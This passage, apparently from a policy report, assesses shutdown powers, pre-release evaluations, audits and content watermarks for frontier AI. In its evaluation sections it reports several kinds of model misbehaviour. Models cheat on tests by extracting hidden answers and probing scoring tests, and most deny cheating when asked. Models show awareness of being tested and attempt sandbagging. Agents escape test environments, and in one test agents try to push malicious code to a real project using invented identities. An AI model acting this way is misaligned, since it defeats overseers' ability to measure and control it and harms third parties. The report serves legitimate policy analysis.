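CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules requiring a shutdown capability and to update the definitions of the companies and models covered. Until then, the bill would cover models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The bill also defines which incidents count, although Roll Call reported that CISA would decide this, so the emergency power could probably apply before the rules were finished. CISA would also have to consider graded steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.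 The standards for how to shut a model down would be voluntary and would come after 180 days, so companies would need a working shutdown capability before there was an agreed way to test it.

The exemption for testing is the bill's largest gap. It covers "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-in began in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The power also would not cover a danger that officials discover before any incident. The June jailbreak had harmed nobody and probably would not have qualified, so officials in the same position would still have turned to export controls.

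Published weights are largely outside the bill too. CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions, but no company would have to recall them. That fits the sponsors' concerns. In August Lieu said the bill was urgent because closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was in committee that month. In late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

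### A verdict on each measure

| Measure | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release to vetted users | Ready in part | Developers already do it, but the law needs a test for which models it covers and a quick way in for defenders under attack |
| Identity checks | Ready in part | Developers could verify account holders for the riskiest models within about a year; checking every user's nationality is not ready |
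| Export controls | Ready now for chips, in part for models | The chip rule is in force and inspectors can check it; the authority over remote use of models is in dispute |
| Security for weights and test environments | Ready now for containment, logging and alarms; in part for weights | Companies know how to do the basics and inspectors can run drills; security against foreign intelligence services takes much longer |
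| Shutdown orders | Ready now for models that companies host; impossible for downloaded weights | The June case showed that it works in hours, but US law needs a clear power |

Of the measures in the table that are ready now, a shutdown order does worst on whether the harm from a mistake would be limited and reversible. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days over a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new. A mistaken order would do less harm if the law made developers practise partial steps in advance, such as cutting off one group of accounts or disabling one ability, so that officials had an option short of a worldwide shutdown. A mistaken containment duty would do far less harm, and the bill's exemption for testing makes that duty more urgent.

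## Evaluations before and after release

Officials need to know what a model can do before they restrict it or switch it off. To find out, they depend on evaluations, which are structured tests that developers and outside testers run before a release and sometimes after it. Voters already know that medicines and aircraft are tested before sale, so a testing requirement would probably appear in the first bills after a disaster. Such a law could require companies to test and publish the results, to let a government run its own tests, or to reach a pass mark before release, which is much harder than the other two.

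### What testers look for

A dangerous-capability test measures the most harmful things a model could help someone do, such as finding a software flaw and writing a working attack. A behavioural test measures whether a model tends to misbehave without being asked to, for instance by cheating or concealing things from its operator. A safeguard test measures the effort needed to get past the protections around a model, usually by having people or other programs try to jailbreak it.

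Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. Testers run capability tests with the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, and Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Safeguard tests are of little use unless testers run them on the version that customers will get. A law that required only "safety testing" would let a company publish a good safeguard result and leave out an alarming capability result, so the law has to name each type of test.

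### One evaluation from start to finish

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the steps are typical of a capability test.

1. Tasks. METR used a set of over 100 coding tasks that take humans anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.
2. Drawing out full ability, which specialists call elicitation. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software.
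3. Scoring. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's "time horizon", as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on work that would take an expert ten hours.
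4. A threshold. Here it was the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework.
5. A decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use for scoring. The test went wrong at the scoring step because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

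| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical level, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was a reasonable basis for an expert opinion, but a regulator who had to defend blocking a release in court would want stronger evidence.

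Of the five steps, only scoring statistics have a settled method, and even there testers have to choose how to treat cheating. Testers have no common set of tasks, and hard tasks become too easy as models improve. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks that June, it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

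There is also no standard for how much elicitation is enough, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. Companies write their own thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing bodies the proposal relied on did not exist yet.

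### The American arrangement of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, but the White House cut this to 30 days over worries about slowing American companies.

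The first is a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The government could therefore see a model well before the public does. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval.

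Secrecy about the benchmark is partly justified because a developer could train a model to do well on published questions. But it also means companies have to ask the government whether the framework applies to them, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The order doesn't define a "trusted partner" either. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) suggests that early contact could let companies influence who the partners are.

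The White House has withheld the framework itself from the public, much as it has the benchmark. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

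Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House's vetting framework leaves out open models. These models may be less capable for now, but testing before release matters most for them because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Critics say this amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models served as a warning to other developers not to refuse, and that OpenAI had this in mind when it agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The controls came ten days after the president ruled out compulsory approval. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have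 been legitimate, but objects that one president can secretly decide who gets the most powerful models. It imagines officials approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other.

The Center for American Progress is liberal and regularly opposes this administration, but others describe the situation in similar terms. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the government was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. In an interview reported by 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" because a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

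The critics are right about the pressure, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A licence applicant normally knows what standard to meet, which office decides and how to appeal. A developer in August knew neither the threshold nor the standard, and the 高 article reports that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work jointly, with no single office in charge. If a disaster happened next month, Congress could not simply make this framework compulsory, because hardly anyone could say what it would require.

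### Europe's duty and Anthropic's proposal

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document attempts to make them misbehave. The Commission can use its enforcement powers to run its own evaluation, but providers don't need permission to release a model. These rules are public and binding, whereas American officials influenced two releases in June under unpublished rules.

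Anthropic wants to go further than either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, argues for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would have to test powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

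Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026), published the same month, is more cautious than the essay. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for the four risks and publish a summary. They would also have to publish an overall risk report every six months that includes any substantially riskier models they use only internally.

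The proposal offers several options for when and how an agency could block a release. The agency could act if the required tests or documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, and another would require it to go to court.

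None of these measures sets a score that a model must reach. Even Anthropic, which argues for a power to block releases, leaves the central question to an evaluator's judgement and admits that a mature network of evaluators does not exist. It has commercial reasons to favour rules it already largely follows, though the revenue and spending thresholds it proposes would exempt small competitors.

### What a clean result proves

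Suppose that a model fails a safeguard test with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones.

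| Clean trials | Failure rates ruled out | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million | 1 |

The last column is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. A clean test can't tell a regulator which it is.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers don't use a model the way testers do. Testers sample ordinary or moderately hostile requests, while an attacker searches for a phrasing that works, repeats it and tells other people. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95 percent. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak within three days of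 the model's release, although the government had reportedly tested the model beforehand.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If a tester writes ten attacks and rephrases each one thirty times, the 300 results may carry little more information than ten would, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Giving a released model new tools, internet access or different instructions also makes the old trials less relevant.

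Ordinary benchmarks also tend to show the best a model can do but not how badly it does on its worst tries. The best result is what matters for a dangerous capability, because an attacker may need only one success, but a regulator needs to know the worst results when assessing safeguards and behaviour.

Aviation has the same statistical problem. The FAA's guidance allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer could fly enough test hours to demonstrate that rate. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and the backup systems that take over when one fails. Amodei's comparison is weakest here, because nobody can do that calculation for a language model.

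Monitoring after release can provide some of the evidence that testing before release cannot. A million monitored uses without a failure would rule out failure rates above 3 in a million, provided that the monitor caught every failure. A developer could therefore release a model in stages and gather evidence from each group of users, although some of the failures would affect real people.

### Models that cheat and models that notice

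Statistics can't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Cheating is common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on July 22 that all five frontier models given cyber tasks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

Days later the institute had an accident similar to the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Between July 25 and 28 it ran 122 evaluation attempts with seven models on two simulated company networks. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and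 invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells the configurations that the institute tested, so the result is better evidence of what the underlying models will do than of what customers would encounter.

Some models also notice when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. If a newer model attacked less often in a rerun of the institute's test, it might be safer, or it might only behave better when it suspects a test. Counting attacks could not show which. Tests that examine a model's internal computations might, but they are much less mature. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found some evidence that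 models are still clumsy at gaming tests. In one of its tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, Sol tried to game the test but was entirely wrong about its purpose in about 70 percent of samples, according to Forkast. A regulator shouldn't count on models staying bad at gaming tests.

Testers can also misconfigure the test environment. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A law that requires companies to run more tests with safeguards off would create more chances for such errors, which is a reason to pass the containment duty at the same time.

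METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

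### Three mandates with different verdicts

| Test of readiness | Test and disclose | Access for a government tester | Pass mark for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Pass: SB 53, the EU Act and Anthropic's draft supply wording | Partial: the US framework is unpublished | Fail: nobody agrees on thresholds or elicitation |
| Outside checking | Partial: anyone can read the results, few can repeat them | Pass: the tester knows whether it got access | Fail: scoring choices can decide the result |
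| People to check | Partial | Partial: a few government teams | Weak |
| Evidence | Indirect | Mixed: officials reportedly tested Fable 5 and its jailbreak still surfaced | Weak |
| Legal authority | Pass in California and the EU | Pass in the EU; US access is voluntary | Missing in the United States |
| Compliance within months | Pass | Pass for the largest developers | Unclear |
| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Pass | Mostly pass, apart from leaks and short delays | Fail: it could block useful models or certify dangerous ones |

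Legislatures could require testing and disclosure now. Developers already publish system cards, and SB 53's transparency report could serve as the base. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a company should also have to state how many trials it ran and how many failed, including unfavorable runs, and whether the safeguards were on. It should explain how it scored cheating, give the result under each scoring method, as METR did, and report how often the model's output described the situation as a test. Testers already have this information. The duty should also cover models that a company uses only internally, which Anthropic's six-monthly reports would partly cover.

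Governments are partly ready to require access for their testers. Europe has the legal power to do so, and American and British officials have shown they can test models before release when companies cooperate. To make testing compulsory, the United States would need an act of Congress, one office in charge, and public rules on which models are covered and what happens after a test, even if the test questions stay classified. The law should require the kind of access OpenAI gave METR, including the model's raw reasoning, as well as records from internal use. Hiring enough testers would probably take most of a year.

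A general pass mark is not ready to be made mandatory. It would depend on a score that can change from 11 hours to over 270 hours because of one scoring decision, and passing would be little evidence of how a model would hold up against determined attackers. A pass mark could also do harm, because a company that needs a low count of bad behaviour has a reason to train away the visible signs.

Legislators could, however, define a failing result for some abilities. If a model writes a working attack in a test, it has that ability, but failing to write one is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. A law could attach a consequence to a specific demonstrated ability, such as limiting release to vetted users until the developer shows that its safeguards work. Hacking is the best candidate, because a tester can run the attack and see whether it works. In biology, nobody can safely carry out the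 last step, so testers rely on questions and partial tasks. The law would also have to make officials compare the model with those already available. Otherwise, it could have the same result as the June order, which by Anthropic's account removed an ability that eight other models had.

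## Outside audits of AI developers

An audit of an AI developer compares what the company does with a written standard. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was a test of the model, which estimated its abilities from what it did under certain conditions. An auditor at OpenAI that month might have asked which internal tests the company's monitors covered, and who could order the on-call staff to stop a run. Those answers would have been more useful in July than METR's estimate, because the monitors did not cover the tests from which the agents escaped.

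### An audit from start to finish

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one of the three state laws that requires audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later.

In Illinois, the auditor checks the company against section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, the report that accompanies each new model, regular summaries, sent to the state, of the risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. But the duty to report incidents is in section 15, so on a literal reading the auditor need not check whether the company reported its incidents.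 An auditor could still examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there are no agreed standards for auditing the safety of frontier models.

An audit's scope determines which models, teams and months the auditor looks at, and how demanding the questions are. Checking whether a company kept its promises is fairly easy. Checking whether its controls work is harder, since the auditor may have to trigger an alarm and see who responds. Whether working controls would be enough to prevent a catastrophe is a scientific question that depends on the same unsettled thresholds as a pass mark for models. Illinois requires auditors to determine whether the company complied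 and to assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. It does not require them to judge whether the company's promises were adequate.

How much of this the auditor can verify depends on their access. The Illinois auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. That probably includes logs, but the act does not mention interviewing staff or running a model. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these limits make sense, because thieves could target security details on an auditor's laptop, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later.

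The audit results in a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, explain the method used and disclose conflicts of interest.

The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those officials can ask to see the report, but the company may also redact the copy they receive. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who can judge whether a redaction was justified.

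A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty, and the company does not have to follow the recommendations. The company can be fined up to $1 million for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a bad report matters mainly as evidence if the Attorney General does.

### Auditors before standards

A voluntary trial is already under way. On December 3, 2026, the six companies that signed the September accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan lists three steps due by December 31: forming an internal safety team, hiring an external auditor, and announcing a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

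The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without any audit results. The board committees may also hold their first reviews without an audit to read.

An experienced auditor hired early can warn a company that a proposed standard is too vague to check. The company can then fix the standard while it is still a draft, which is easier than changing a rule already in use. But an auditor that helps design the controls will later be judging its own work. Companies could avoid this by letting the auditor comment on drafts but not write them.

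The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous work that a company's own staff usually do, and an outside auditor checks whether they do it. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could write six different ones, and nobody could compare the resulting audits. When the auditors are hired, their contracts will be the most informative documents, because they should show what the auditors may see and whether anyone outside the company will receive their findings.

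### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The laws regulate auditors and do not require developers to undergo audits, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they do.

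SB 813 creates a state designation for expert assessors, called "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements and criteria. It expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. A developer might still want an assessment, because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm must treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

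AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, without registering from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors:

- may not audit systems or controls that they materially designed or ran;
- may not assign someone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months;
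- must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years;
- must state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access.

The last rule would improve the Illinois act, because readers could then tell a clean result from one where the auditor saw very little. The ten-year rule could clash with Illinois's rule, which lets a developer stop an auditor from keeping copies. A firm that wanted one audit to serve both states would have to negotiate over this.

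Registration does little to guarantee an auditor's skill, because auditors describe their own services, procedures and any certifications, and the state investigates only if someone complains. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead of most of these requirements.

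| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | Promised, with no penalty |
| Who may do it? | A competent third party with no financial tie to the developer | Assessors may apply for a state designation | Registered auditors only | An external auditor |
| Who gets the report? | The company, then the public and the state with redactions | The law does not specify | The company | Not specified in the published dates |
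| Key date | January 1, 2028 | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registration from January 1, 2029 | Hire by December 31, 2026 |

### Who could do the work

Few organizations have examined a frontier developer from the inside. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI have the technical staff for audits, but they test models or investigate incidents by invitation. None of them was set up to certify each year that a company follows its rules.

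Accounting and certification firms have the opposite strengths. They know how to sample records, interview staff and write findings that will stand up in court, but few of their employees understand how an agent might tamper with its own transcript. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that one such firm, Schellman, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. The standard sets no limit on catastrophic risk. Illinois would let an accounting firm qualify as an auditor by employing or contracting with people who know frontier safety, so the most likely auditor in 2028 is a partnership between the two kinds of organization.

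*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, concludes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". California's register could give a first count of auditors, but it need not open until 2029. The audits would need only a modest number of people. If six companies each needed a team of ten for three months, the work would total 15 person-years. But all 60 people might have to work at the same time, and the companies they audit would like to hire many of them.

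Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit is an older problem. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. California's SB 813 has the same rule on fees. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. With about five frontier companies in the market, by Khan's count, losing one client could cost a specialist auditor a fifth of its income. Khan mentions two common remedies, rotating auditors and having someone independent select them. Neither state requires either remedy, and rotation would be hard with so few firms.

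Such conflicts have been serious in financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. AI audits have no such board, and California's complaint system is a much weaker substitute.

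Khan suggests that government staff could do the audits themselves. Private assessors make sense where there is too much work for officials, as in FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, but officials could handle five companies. Official auditors could start sooner, would not depend on the companies for fees, and could use classified information about threats. But they would be as hard to recruit as incident investigators, and CAISI might end up auditing companies that had helped it write the methods. An administration could also use audits to reward or punish particular companies. As a compromise, the state could appoint private auditors and bill the developers. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its act, so the act would need only a small amendment to allow this.

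### Grades of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so readers need to know how much checking each one involved. American accountants classify their work by the level of assurance it gives. An "examination" gives reasonable assurance, while a "review" involves less testing and gives only limited assurance. AB 1405 applies these professional standards to accountants who audit AI, but it doesn't specify which level an audit must reach.

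In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A legislature could require the lowest level at first and raise the requirement later without rewriting the rest of the law. The top level would need access and methods that nobody has yet shown to work at a frontier company.

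### Whether a mandate can create its own auditors

Khan's main criticism is that the methods and assessing bodies OpenAI's proposal takes for granted would take years to build. If Congress cancelled the state laws when it passed the proposal, the country could lose working rules before their replacements were ready. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's bills partly because national and international standards were still being developed.

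OpenAI favors starting now, and Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that waiting too long is now a greater risk than an imperfect first step. OpenAI supported SB 315 and both California bills, though it would prefer federal rules for assessors. It also wants federal law to replace state frontier-safety laws, so its support for the state bills is less of a concession than it might seem.

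The stronger argument for a mandate is that nobody will build a firm to audit frontier developers unless they know the developers must buy audits. Illinois has given potential auditors almost 18 months' notice and a guaranteed set of customers. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, which would also give auditors practice.

A long lead time does not guarantee that what a mandate depends on will be ready. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Railroads had seven years to meet the train-control mandate and missed the deadline. Failure to prepare for an audit mandate would probably be less visible than a missing braking system, because a company can always obtain some kind of audit on time. If auditors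 are scarce in 2028, Illinois will probably get thin reports, and the act sets no minimum depth that would let the state reject them.

### Ready in part, for a narrow audit

| Test | Audit of whether a company follows its rules | Audit of whether its safeguards are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Partial: Illinois supplies the duty and the report's contents, but no shared method exists | Fail: nobody agrees on thresholds |
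| Outside checking | Partial: officials can see that an audit took place, but redactions hide its quality | Fail: two competent auditors could disagree |
| People to check | Weak now, with few companies to cover | Weak |
| Evidence | Indirect: long use in finance, with serious failures; experts disagree about AI | Weak |
| Legal authority | Pass in Illinois from 2028; no federal duty | Missing in the United States |
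| Compliance within months | Partial: companies can open their records sooner than auditors can hire | Fail |
| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Mostly pass, apart from leaks and false comfort | Partial: approval could encourage a dangerous release |

Audits that check whether a company follows its own rules could be ready within about a year of a disaster, but audits of whether those rules are adequate are not ready. Calling the first kind a "safety audit" would mislead the public about what the auditor had checked.

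In the first months after an incident, a government could require a narrower audit. An auditor can establish from records and a few drills whether monitors covered every internal test, whether test systems could reach the internet, whether agents could alter their own logs, who had the authority to stop a run, and whether the company reported the incidents recorded in its files. This work requires engineers but no new science. A legislature could add these checks to the Illinois text and amend it so that the state chooses the auditor, officials receive the unredacted report, and the company has a deadline for fixing each material deviation. Because there are so few companies to audit, government staff could do the first round while private auditors hired and trained their own.

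## Labels and provenance for AI-generated content

China, the European Union and California already require companies that make AI images and video to mark them. The marks are a form of content provenance, information attached to or hidden in a file that shows where it came from. After an incident involving a faked video or a cloned voice, legislators would probably copy these rules first, because the wording already exists. Marking works well when the company that made the content wants people to know its origin, but it works badly against people who don't want the origin of what they post to be known.

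### Signed metadata

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Users see its records as "Content Credentials". They work like this:

1. The program that makes or edits a file writes a record of what it did, for instance that a certain AI model generated the image on a certain date.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
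3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate linking that key to the company.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature.

If both match, the named company signed this file and nobody has changed it since. The record could still be false. For example, a camera pointed at a screen showing a fake would produce a photograph with a valid signature. A missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot is a new file without the old file's metadata.

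Some metadata is unsigned. Meta's image generator writes a standard field into the file header, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), and anyone with the right software can edit or delete such a field.

### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual forms as subtle patterns in the pixels of an image, the waveform of a recording, or the word choice of a text. People can't see or hear the pattern, but a detector built for it can find it. Google's watermark is called SynthID, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among the company's partners.

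A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or altered a file, but it doesn't show how much the system changed. *SB 1000* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how someone could make a real picture look fake by running it through a generator that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. The committee also warns that screenshots, file compression and image editors can strip watermarks fairly easily. Each detector finds only the watermarks it was built for, so if Google's tool finds nothing, the file could still have come from any generator that doesn't use SynthID.

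### Detectors that judge the content alone

Detectors of this type work without the cooperation of whoever made the content, which makes them attractive after a disaster, when the worst fakes are likely to carry no marks. Developers train them on many real and AI-generated examples, and the detector estimates which group a new file resembles. They can misclassify both real and AI-generated content, and they become less accurate as image generators improve.

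NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs of the U.S.–Iran war through five commercial detectors in April and May. ScamAI wrongly labeled six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT labeled three, and AI or Not labeled one. Hive and Sightengine classified all 15 correctly, but with so few photographs, their true error rates could still be as high as about 18 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

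When fakes are rare, most of the pictures flagged by even a fairly accurate detector are real. Suppose people post 10,000 pictures of an explosion and 100 are fakes. A detector that flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real pictures would flag 90 fakes and 495 real ones, so more than four in five of the flagged pictures would be real.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

Text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a lasting mark has to be in the words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Researchers have refined it since, but the statistics are easiest to follow in the original paper.

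A language model writes one word or word-piece at a time, choosing from candidates it has scored. Before each choice, the watermarking scheme uses the preceding word-piece to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest, then slightly raises the scores of the favoured candidates. The split changes at every step, so readers don't notice the bias. A detector that knows the rule can rebuild each list and count how often the model chose a favoured candidate.

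If each list holds half the vocabulary, someone writing without the watermark lands on it about half the time. In a text of 200 word-pieces that means 100 hits, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. Suppose the detector counts 130:

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the count and the count expected by chance. About one in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would score this high by chance, so the score is strong evidence of the watermark.

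Now suppose someone rewrites the passage, by hand or with another model, and the hits fall to 112. Then z is 12/7.07 = 1.7, and about one unmarked text in 22 would score at least that high. If a university treated this score as proof and checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would accuse around 450 students.

The watermark is also hard to detect in short texts, even if nobody has rewritten them. A message of 40 word-pieces with the same share of favoured choices has 26 of them where chance would give 20, so z is only 1.9. Computer code and factual answers are hard to mark too, since the model often has only one good next word. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the watermark out.

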